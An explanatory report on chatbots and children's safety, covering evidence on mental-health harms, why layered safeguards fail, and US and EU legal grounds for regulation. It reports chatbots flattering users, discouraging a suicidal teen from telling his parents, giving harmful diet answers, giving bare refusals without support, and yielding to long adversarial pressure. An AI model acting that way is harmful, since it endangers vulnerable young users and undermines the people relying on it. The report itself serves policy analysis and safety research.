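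There is less evidence on self-harm and suicide. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide or their willingness to seek help. On eating disorders, Nagata and colleagues cite a study in Mexico that linked AI use with lower body satisfaction, and a study of 600 students in Pakistan with a similar result. Both measured body image rather than illness, and the Mexican study concerned AI-generated pictures of oneself. In CCDH's 2025 test, ChatGPT gave a higher share of harmful answers on eating disorders than on any other subject, but the review cites no study that tracked whether such conversations came before an eating disorder.

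On violence, the review cites one cross-sectional study that linked AI use with aggression and attention problems in children. The review has no section on drug use.

Clinical case reports describe severe outcomes, mostly psychosis, in detail. In some cases, delusions first appeared after intense chatbot use, while in others the chatbot reinforced existing symptoms. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) reviews such cases, but its numbered "cases" include a survey of 1,004 university students and a theoretical article.

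### Why is the cause so hard to establish?

*I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, found that chatbots with a warm, personal style appeal most to those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. In Britain, the online safety charity Internet Matters (2025) found that one in six vulnerable children used chatbots because they wanted a friend.

This can strongly distort a comparison. In the Australian figures, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, against 8% of all children. That means roughly 16% of companion users had a diagnosis, compared with about 7% of other children. A researcher comparing the two groups would find diagnoses more than twice as common among companion users, even if companions had no effect on anyone.

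Adjusting for earlier mental health helps, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. A break-up or bullying could make a teenager both more depressed and more likely to talk to a chatbot at night, and few surveys ask about such events. The effect may also run in both directions, as Nagata and colleagues suspect, with distress leading to use and some kinds of use deepening the distress.

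Case reports can't settle whether chatbots harm children because they have no comparison group. When most teenagers use chatbots, most teenagers who harm themselves will have used one, whether or not it played any part. A transcript can still be strong evidence about a single case. Zuromski and colleagues write that in one of the deaths that led to lawsuits, a chatbot discouraged a 16-year-old from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Such a reply is dangerous however it is interpreted, and a court can weigh it. But a regulator can't learn from it how many other children received a similar reply, or what they did next.

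The companies could answer part of this from their logs. They can see, for example, how many teenagers tap on a crisis line after a chatbot suggests it, but outside researchers have no access to that data. This makes the persona tests harder to interpret, because they treat a hotline number as a mark of a good reply. In one study of adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis, none reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them, and some found the referral distressing. If teenagers behave the same way, a chatbot could pass the tests while helping very few of them.

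### Do chatbots help some young people?

Many children report good experiences with chatbots. In the Australian survey, 85% of users had felt something positive while using one, and 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted, rising to 51% among children with a disability. Negative feelings were also common, at 47%. These were most often confusion and annoyance, though 14% of users had felt sad, upset or hurt. Robb and Mann found that 39% of teenagers who used AI companions had applied social skills they practised there, such as starting a conversation, in real life. Most users (80%) still spent more time with friends than with companions, so the typical user has not replaced friends with AI.

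The most striking claim of benefit comes from a study, cited by Zuromski and colleagues, of students who used an AI companion. Of these students, 3% said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. This is the same kind of evidence as a teenager's statement that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, and it deserves similar weight. Neither has a comparison group, and nobody can know what these students would have done without the app. The students were all 18 or over, and there is no equivalent study of minors.

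The realistic alternative to a chatbot also matters. According to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode within a year, and 40% of those received no mental health care. For these untreated teenagers, the alternative may be no help at all rather than a therapist, and a ban would remove the chatbot without providing anything else.

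But feeling better is weak evidence that a child was helped. In the Australian survey, 62% of users had felt "reassured or proved right", and a chatbot that agrees with everything will make children feel that way even when they are wrong. Children would also report a conversation as good if it made them feel understood, but Zuromski and colleagues warn that a teenager who feels understood by a chatbot may put off telling a parent or doctor while the illness gets worse.

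### What study would settle the matter?

Zuromski and colleagues propose following teenagers at high risk, for instance after a stay in a psychiatric ward. Participants would answer short questions several times a day about their mood, any suicidal thoughts and who they had turned to. They would also share their chat transcripts, which users can download themselves, so the researchers would not need a company's permission. Researchers could then check whether a teenager's suicidal thoughts became stronger or weaker in the hours after a particular kind of chatbot reply.

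This would be much stronger than the present evidence because it compares each teenager with themselves on other days. It would still leave some doubt, since a terrible afternoon can cause both the conversation and the thoughts that follow.

Random assignment would remove that doubt, but no ethics committee would let researchers expose children to harmful replies. Operators could instead add a new safeguard to teenage accounts in random order over several months. If 1% of teenage users had a crisis within six months and the safeguard prevented a quarter of those crises, a trial would need about 22,000 teenagers with the safeguard and 22,000 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough teenage users for a trial of that size, which a university could not recruit. The researchers would also have to measure crises through surveys or hospital records, because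 teenagers might respond to a safeguard only by no longer mentioning suicide to the chatbot, which would look like an improvement in the chat logs.

A trial like this would show whether a safeguard prevents harm. Character.AI's ban offers a way to study a separate question, whether minors would be better off without companions altogether. From November 2025, users just under 18 lost open-ended chat while users just over 18 kept it. The two groups differ little except in age, so comparing their mental health before and after the ban would come close to an experiment, at least for teenagers near 18.

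## Why do chatbots produce harmful content despite their safeguards?

Most large operators use several safeguards to prevent harmful replies to children. Each stops some dangerous content, but they tend to miss the same kinds of message. Some failures also come from the rules the safeguards enforce, or from how developers train the model.

### One message through the safeguards

Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells an AI assistant that she has stopped eating lunch. A few messages later, she asks how to lose a lot of weight before a school trip in three weeks.

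Developers worked on the training data long before she opened the app. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes removing sexual abuse material from that data so that the model never develops the ability to produce it. This filtering suits content with no legitimate use, but it does little about the girl's question, because a model trained without any text about calories or anorexia couldn't help a worried parent either. eSafety also warns that a model can combine lawful training material into unlawful output.

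Developers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with sympathy, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content. A model with this training would probably refuse a plain request for a starvation diet. But training only makes a bad reply less likely, and it works best on problems the developer has targeted. In hard test conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 51% of the time in August 2025 and 98% after further training that October. The company built these tests from cases its models had handled badly, so neither figure measures how the model performs in ordinary use.

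The next safeguard is the operator's hidden instructions, which can tell the model that the user is a teenager and that questions about dieting call for extra care. An operator can quickly add an instruction to every conversation, as Nomi did when it told all its companions to reject encouragement of self-harm. However, the model processes the instruction as text, along with everything the girl has written, and may not follow it.

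An input classifier checks her message before the model answers. It can catch an open statement that she wants to hurt herself, but her question looks like one that millions of dieters ask. Only the remark about lunch makes it worrying, and a classifier that reads one message at a time will miss the connection. A more sensitive classifier also flags more harmless messages. Suppose one message in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 950 dangerous ones, miss 50 and flag 9,990 harmless ones.

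The model's reply depends partly on chance. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) quotes Common Sense Media's view that "some homogeneity is preferable to variability" when the stakes are so high. The model may also refuse to answer without offering adequate guidance. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. They found this kind of refusal in 84% of the replies about self-harm and mental health.

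An output classifier then checks the reply. This is often easier, because a starvation diet is recognisable whatever question led to it, though a reply that only praised the girl's willpower would be harder to catch. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers flag, with stricter protection for minors, but admits that some harmful content has got through because a classifier rated its severity too low.

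Filters around the model can still greatly reduce harmful content. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that Meta AI's app resisted nearly all the audit's attempts to obtain such content, because a classifier blocked them before the model could answer. Gemini's app, however, was no safer than its API.

Human reviewers see very few conversations. In child exploitation cases, OpenAI's experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to read a conversation that the classifier misses, and even when it flags one, the child may already have seen the reply. Two of the four companion services that eSafety questioned had no dedicated safety staff.

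If three safeguards each independently missed 10% of dangerous exchanges, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But an ambiguous question about dieting is difficult for every safeguard for much the same reason. If all three missed exactly the same exchanges, one in ten would get through.

### Rules that allowed harmful replies

Safeguards can't be expected to stop content that a company's own rules permit. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots, according to Willison (2025). One passage allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations.

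Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, the company called their inclusion an error. That is hard to accept, given that several departments had approved the text.

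The document defined the limits of acceptable replies, which were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, so it doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children. But a contractor who followed it would have marked a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable, and a classifier built to the same standard would have allowed it.

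### Training on approval

Developers commonly fine-tune models on human judgements. People compare two answers, or users rate a chatbot's answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, this also rewards agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot might accept the girl's belief that she is too heavy instead of questioning it, as a good friend would.

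*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download on invented conversations with Chinese teenagers. In ten of these, the user built up a relationship with the chatbot and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. The model with the best overall score on conversations still made the risky behaviour easier in six of the ten, so a good average score can hide this weakness. However, the sample is small, another AI model did the scoring, and the test can't show which part of the training caused these failures.

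The companion services Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told eSafety that they fine-tuned their models on users' past conversations, which may strengthen the models' tendency to flatter users. All three said they used classifiers to detect harmful material in that process, but a classifier built to detect self-harm or abuse will not remove flattery.

### Fiction and role-play

Role-play is difficult to safeguard because a teenager may use a character to talk about their own life, and the words can be the same as in pure fiction. Stories can acceptably include villains who threaten people and grieving characters who despair, and a chatbot that played every character as a cautious counsellor would be useless for fiction.

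Chai told eSafety that it deliberately avoids sentiment analysis, which detects emotions such as distress from a user's wording, because the technique doesn't suit storytelling. Instead, it tries to classify the conversation's purpose. Chai's objection is reasonable, since sad scenes would constantly trigger false alarms, but purpose is also hard to judge when a user has two at once.

General-purpose assistants make similar mistakes. OpenAI gave the example of someone who has gone two nights without sleep and excitedly tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The model might "infer play", respond with curiosity and so reinforce a dangerous belief. For minors, the company now avoids part of the problem with a blanket rule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version should not take part in romantic role-play or use romantic language.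 This rule is easier to apply than judging each story, but it also excludes some harmless ones.

### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. The company said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that breaks the rules. One likely reason is that, as the conversation grows, the original instructions make up less of the text the model works from, and the messages that have set the conversation's tone make up more.

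Newer research supports the admission. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that at first refused harmful requests became much more likely to comply when a user kept pressing for up to about 100 turns. Replies can also get worse without becoming dangerous. When Arif and colleagues had a simulated child ask five questions in a row, the quality of many models' answers fell, mainly because the models gave more bare refusals and less emotional support. Telling the model the child's age raised the scores but didn't measurably slow the decline.

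OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the changes improved safe responses by 50%. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so that could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The company still calls this work a "difficult, long-term challenge".

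### How rare failures add up

Even a very reliable chatbot will sometimes give a harmful reply to a user who talks to it for hours. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, a conversation with 200 replies has about an 18% chance of including at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

Harmful replies cluster because replies in the same conversation share a subject and a user, and each harmful reply becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next. If the average rate stays at 0.1%, clustering means that fewer conversations contain a harmful reply, but those that do contain more of them. Suppose that every conversation has 200 replies, and that in one conversation out of 50 each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, while the rest carry no risk. The average is still 0.1%, but only about 2% of conversations contain a harmful reply, and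 those contain ten on average. A girl who has stopped eating lunch is more likely than most users to have one of these conversations.

A long conversation is more likely to produce a harmful reply when safeguards weaken as it goes on. Companies and researchers often test short exchanges, so a measured rate of 0.1% may apply only to the start of a conversation. If the risk rose steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 0.5% at the 200th, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 45%.

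OpenAI applies similar logic in one of its security tests. An automated attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe assistance in any of them.

### Unknown ages

A reply that suits an adult may be wrong for a 14-year-old, and the model often has no indication of the user's age. OpenAI has said it originally specified a single ideal behaviour for all users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) argues that current safety training in general is implicitly designed for a typical adult.

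Telling a model the user's age helps considerably. Arif and colleagues asked the same questions with and without a statement that the user was aged 7 to 11. On a scale from 1 to 5, no model averaged above 3.31 without the statement, and every model exceeded 3.8 with it. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that on another benchmark, KORA, all 32 models improved when told the child's age, by 26 points on average. The gain was only 14 points in psychological and emotional safety, which includes some of the subjects that worry regulators most.

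CCDH's testers got harmful answers from ChatGPT even on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, so better age checks would remove only one cause of harmful replies.

### User-made characters and borrowed models

The operator of a service such as Character.AI controls the filters, but it can't review millions of user-written character descriptions by hand. Chai uses classifiers to find characters unsuitable for children and removes them from its public feed and default search, but this only works for characters the classifiers detect.

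In September 2025, about a third of Character.AI's models were its own, roughly half were commercial models that were already fine-tuned, and the rest came from online communities. An operator may not know what data was used to train a model it didn't build. Safeguards can also have gaps when another company hosts the model. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

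Steel and colleagues point out that every app inherits the strengths and weaknesses of its underlying model. Switching models may not help, because each of the 13 models that Wang and colleagues tested gave risky replies to more than half of the questions about meeting strangers or online contacts in person. An operator using any of them would need to add its own safeguard for that subject.

### Does the pursuit of engagement play a part?

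Many critics blame companies' commercial interest in keeping users talking. In 2025, Common Sense Media described ChatGPT as "designed to keep conversations going, not to end them", according to Axios. Steel and colleagues argue more broadly that companies have a reason to correct excessive caution, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to competitors. They see little market pressure to correct excessive permissiveness, because companies rarely lose the customers their chatbots harm, and often nobody else finds out about the harm.

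OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention and says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but some of OpenAI's actions fit the claim. It reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, and it trained GPT-5 to discourage the emotional reliance that would bring people back.

KORA's results also complicate the theory that a friendly, humanlike manner causes the failures. Models that avoided acting like a human companion scored hardly any better on safety overall, according to Herlin. The best predictor of a high score was how often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. However, KORA acknowledges that the short simulated conversations in its tests of children's apps miss the attachment that can build up over weeks, which is where a design meant to hold attention would probably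 do the most damage.

Commercial pressure helps explain why a company might leave a known weakness unfixed, but it explains less about why a chatbot gives a particular harmful reply. It also doesn't make failure inevitable. Anthropic competes for many of the same users as OpenAI and Google, yet the attempts by Steel and colleagues succeeded only 2% of the time against its model, compared with 62% for each of the other two companies' models.

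## On what legal and ethical grounds can governments make demands?

Suppose a company advertises its AI assistant as safe for teenagers. A 15-year-old girl tells the chatbot her age and asks how to lose weight quickly, and it gives her a diet that a doctor would call starvation. Governments can act on this reply under several older kinds of law, without needing one written for chatbots, and some also have online safety statutes. These laws require different proof, and some cover only part of the harmful content at issue.

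| Legal ground | What the authority or injured person must show | Content it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection: deception | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choice | Any content that contradicts the company's claims |
| Consumer protection: unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Any content that injures users or is likely to |
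| Product liability | A defective design or inadequate warning that caused an injury | Any content that injures a user |
| Criminal law on child sexual abuse material | Material that sexualises a child, and usually knowledge or intent | Sexual content only |
| Children's privacy law | Unlawful collection or use of a child's data | None directly |
| Online safety statutes | Failure to assess risks or to take proportionate steps against them | The kinds of content that the statute covers |

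### Consumer protection law

In the United States, an authority can win a consumer protection case by showing that a practice was either deceptive or unfair. To decide whether a claim or omission is deceptive, the FTC asks whether it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and whether it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's point of view, so a safety slogan aimed at teenagers or parents is judged by how a reasonable teenager or parent would understand it.

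The FTC doesn't have to prove actual injury (Fair, 2019), so the invented company could lose even if the girl ignored the diet. One bad reply would hardly make the slogan misleading, though, because no reasonable parent expects perfection. The authority would need evidence that the chatbot gave such replies fairly often or that the company knew of the weakness. Persona tests can provide evidence of how often such replies occur.

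The more specific a company's safety claims are, the weaker its possible defence that "safe" is only a vague boast. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state suits whose main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states count even the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings among these claims. A company can also deceive by omission. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, Kentucky's complaint cites a failure to disclose that chatbots could assure children the bots were real.

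A company could face an unfairness claim even if it made no promises. In a June 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General pleads unfair, deceptive and unconscionable practices as separate counts. Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

In the invented case, illness from starvation would be a substantial injury. The company would argue that the girl could have ignored the advice and that her parents could have supervised her. But a teenager at risk of an eating disorder would find it hard to reject such advice, and her parents may never see it. The company would also cite all the chatbot's benefits to users, while the authority would count only what users would lose if the chatbot stopped writing starvation diets for minors. The second comparison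 is fairer because the authority isn't asking the company to withdraw the chatbot. The company could still fairly object that a stricter filter would also block some harmless questions about food.

### Product liability

Product liability law lets injured people recover damages from whoever made or sold a dangerous product. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Florida's complaint sets out two common tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether its risks outweigh its benefits, which usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

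The girl's lawyers could meet either test. Few people would expect an assistant sold as safe for teenagers to write a starvation diet, and some companies' models resist requests for harmful content far better than others, which shows that a safer alternative exists. Her lawyers could also argue failure to warn, which requires that the company knew of the danger or had reason to know. In a suit over a university shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker here, because the girl gave her age and asked about weight loss, and researchers had publicly reported the same kind of failure. But a warning might not have changed what she did, in which case the lack of one did not cause her harm.

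The harder question is whether a chatbot's words are a product at all. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. A diet plan closely resembles those ideas, but the publisher had not written the book, while the invented company built a system that composed a plan for one child. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a Florida boy's death, the judge allowed claims about defects in the app but not claims about the ideas expressed in it. The girl's lawyers would therefore focus on the missing safeguard rather than the text of the diet. In the European Union, a 2024 directive removes part of the doubt by counting software as a product if it is put on the market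 after 9 December 2026.

Her lawyers would also have to prove that the diet caused her illness. The company would dispute this if she already had an eating disorder or had found similar diets elsewhere. If she never followed the diet, she would have no product liability claim.

### Criminal law, privacy law and online safety statutes

Laws against child sexual abuse material carry the heaviest penalties but don't cover the diet. They also have gaps when applied to chatbots. The US federal definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions, so prosecutors would have to show that a sexual text about a child was legally obscene, which is harder. Most offences also require knowledge or intent, and a company seldom knows of a particular reply when its model produces it. These laws are therefore easier to apply to a person who uses a chatbot to make abuse images, or a company that knowingly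 lets this continue, than to a company whose filter failed. Victims can also bring civil suits, as in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026), where three teenagers from Tennessee allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into abuse material.

The main US children's privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), protects only children under 13, so it would not help the girl. It applies to services directed at children and to operators that actually know they are collecting a child's data. These operators must notify parents, get their verifiable consent, let them review the data, and keep the data secure. COPPA does not regulate what a chatbot says, but it can affect who uses one, because an operator that can't get parents' consent may have to keep young children out. Florida alleges that violating COPPA is an unfair practice under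 state law.

European data protection law covers users of every age. If a girl asks a chatbot for diet advice, her weight and eating habits could count as health data, which companies may process only under strict conditions. When a company relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent must give that consent if the child is under the age limit, which each country sets between 13 and 16. The company must also build data protection into its service and assess high risks in advance. A regulator could punish the company for mishandling the girl's data, but would need another law to penalise it for the chatbot's advice.

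Online safety statutes fit this problem best because they regulate a company's precautions. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, services within its scope must assess the risks their content poses to children and take proportionate steps to reduce them. The regulator would ask whether the invented company had considered eating disorders, tested its chatbot with teenage accounts and fixed what it found, and could act before any child became ill. The objection is that "proportionate" is vague, so one company may block too much out of caution while another writes a thorough assessment and changes little. Regulators can reduce both problems by publishing codes that describe adequate measures and by testing the product as well as reading the company's assessment.

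### Why American law treats sex and diets differently

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits most of these grounds. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict lawful speech because of its subject or message. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass this test. Minors also have free speech rights. When a federal court temporarily blocked Florida's limits on teenagers' social media accounts, it listed rights to learn, view films and play video games without parents' permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily*.

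Sexual material is the main exception. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a shopkeeper's conviction for selling magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old, although adults could lawfully buy them. The Constitution does not protect obscene material, and the Court let states define obscenity more broadly for minors. New York needed only a rational basis for believing that the magazines harmed children, not scientific proof.

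California tried to extend this reasoning to violence by banning the sale of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). It found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children and noted that many fairy tales are violent. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California's evidence did not satisfy. The studies showed correlation rather than causation, and the effects were small and no different from those of cartoons, which the state had not restricted.

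*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) strengthened the exception for sexual material. The Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. It reasoned that the state may require proof of age because minors have no right to see such material, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

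A state could therefore probably stop chatbots from holding sexually explicit chats with minors. A ban on giving minors extreme diets would face the same test as California's ban on violent games. Most studies of chatbots and mental health also show only correlations, and few concern eating disorders. Critics would ask why a chatbot can't give a 15-year-old the same advice as a diet book. The state could reply that a book can't detect its reader's age or tailor a plan to her. A ban limited to extreme diet instructions would be more likely to survive than a ban on all content that praises thinness. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court made a similar distinction when it struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even with words.

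Deception claims avoid most of this difficulty because the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. A state that challenges a company's slogan as deceptive doesn't have to defend a rule about what chatbots can say about diets.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

All this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, which courts have not settled. *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, describes the argument that a reply is only a statistical prediction with no intent to communicate, and the opposing argument that it works just as human writing does. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that free speech barred the claims against it, but the judge disagreed "at least for now", the news agency AP reported.

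The best argument for protecting chatbot output is that people have a right to receive information, whether or not a machine can intend anything. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that, without this protection, a government could decide what chatbots may say about marriage or gender. This is a good reason to protect political and factual answers, but it doesn't follow that a company may design a product for children without any care.

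In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that chatbots deserve much weaker protection than social media. He sees them as services that respond to individual users rather than as public squares, and he cites *Paxton* in support of age checks and parental oversight. But that decision concerned only sexual material. Masnick and Gellis, of the technology site Techdirt, warned that courts would stretch it to other content.

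### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled yet on a statute specifically about AI companions. The closest ruling on an AI statute concerns a Minnesota law against tools that make nude images of real people. In September 2026 a federal judge let the state enforce it while xAI's challenge continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The judge said little about free speech because the decision was based on xAI's wait of almost three months before suing, as Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) complains.

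Rulings on social media are a better guide, although most are preliminary and they conflict. Virginia limited under-16s to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent agreed to more. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reports that a judge blocked the law in February 2026 because its exemptions for news, sports, gaming and some other sites made it a restriction based on content. A chatbot law with many exemptions could be blocked for the same reason. An exemption for customer service bots might survive if it depended on what the product does rather than what it talks about.

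Courts may also block laws that impose vague duties to prevent harm. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes an Arkansas law that prohibits platforms from using designs that could cause a user to develop an eating disorder, buy drugs or commit suicide. Many people want something similar from a chatbot law. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that the law was vague and violated free speech, and a judge blocked it in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In an earlier Arkansas case, over age checks, the judge found "no evidence that the Act will be effective", according to Route Fifty's *Judge strikes down Arkansas social media law* (2025). Even sympathetic judges may feel bound by precedent. Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) explains that a Texas court acknowledged that suicides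 had followed chatbot conversations but still blocked a law on app stores, citing *Brown*.

Some newer decisions favour the states. Masnick and Gellis report, with disapproval, that a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's social media law for minors in June 2026. In August, Judge Davila refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he saw such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than speech. This reasoning might help a state regulate features that keep a teenager talking. It would help less with regulating what a chatbot says, such as the diet, because a chatbot writes new sentences while a feed only arranges posts.

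Even requiring a warning raises First Amendment issues, Lawfare notes, because it forces a company to speak. A federal court found that Colorado probably violated free speech by making platforms tell minors about the health effects of social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). A requirement to tell users they are talking to a machine should be easier to defend, because nobody disputes that fact.

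### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides a separate defence by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. The protection does not apply if the service helped create or develop the content, and it does not block federal criminal prosecutions.

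The company's model wrote the diet in response to the girl's question. A company could argue that its model merely recombines other people's text, but Boies Schiller Flexner consider this hard to sustain when the model produces new text rather than reproducing a source. In *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) argues that without protection companies may innovate less and withdraw useful tools. Those risks are real, but the usual reason for Section 230, that a platform can't check everything strangers post, is weaker here because a company can train and test its own model, even if it can't predict every reply.

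The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements. Investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had taken scammers' ideas and written some of the false claims itself. In March 2026 the judge refused to apply Section 230 at that early stage because Meta had created that language, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. On the same day he dismissed a similar case in which Meta had only promoted the scammers' content. By the same logic, Section 230 might protect Character.AI when it recommends a character that a user wrote, but not when its model writes the character's replies. The ruling is a useful precedent but not a firm one, because the investors lost in June when the judge found that securities law barred their case, which relied on the claim that Meta had made false statements.

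Higher courts may take years to give an answer. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a federal appeals court held that a company can't immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection. The company must usually continue with the case first, which gives it a reason to settle.

The two defences are also hard to combine. To use Section 230, a company must argue that someone else provided the chatbot's words, but its free speech defence is stronger if the words are its own. It can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information.

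### The ethical case for and against intervention

The most common ethical argument for government intervention is that children are more vulnerable than adults and still developing their judgement. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied this idea to digital services in General Comment 25 (2021), which calls on states to protect children from harmful content and to make companies assess their effects on children's rights. The comment interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified.

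The Committee says protection should follow children's evolving capacities, loosening as they mature. This is its answer to the objection that childhood is too broad a category, since a 17-year-old has more in common with an adult than with a nine-year-old. The answer supports stricter defaults for younger users more than one rule for everyone under 18. The objection matters little in the invented case, because a starvation diet would not benefit even a mature 15-year-old.

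Another argument is that the company is responsible because it chose the design, earns money from it and can see failures across millions of conversations, while a family sees one. It can usually reduce the danger at lower cost than anyone else. The company may be less to blame for the girl's illness because she asked for the diet and might have found one elsewhere, but it still had a duty to take precautions, especially after an advertisement told her parents that the product was safe.

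Uncertainty about harm is a more serious objection. If researchers don't know whether chatbots damage children's mental health overall, the state may be restricting something useful. The evidence needed depends on what the restriction would take away from children. They lose almost nothing when a chatbot refuses to write starvation diets, so weak evidence is enough to justify requiring that. A ban on chatbots for minors would also take away homework help and, for some lonely teenagers, company, so it needs much stronger evidence than governments have so far.

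Parents' authority can support arguments for or against government demands. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that families differ too much for bans or broad content limits. She instead proposes better parental controls and a signal that parents can switch on once to tell apps that a device belongs to a child. Technology companies help to fund the think tank that published her report, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, but her proposal respects parents' choices, and she also favours specific rules for conversations about suicide. However, parents can't control what they don't know about, and in the Australian survey, fewer than half of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it. Parents also can't test a chatbot's safeguards, though they are well placed to decide whether a child may use it.

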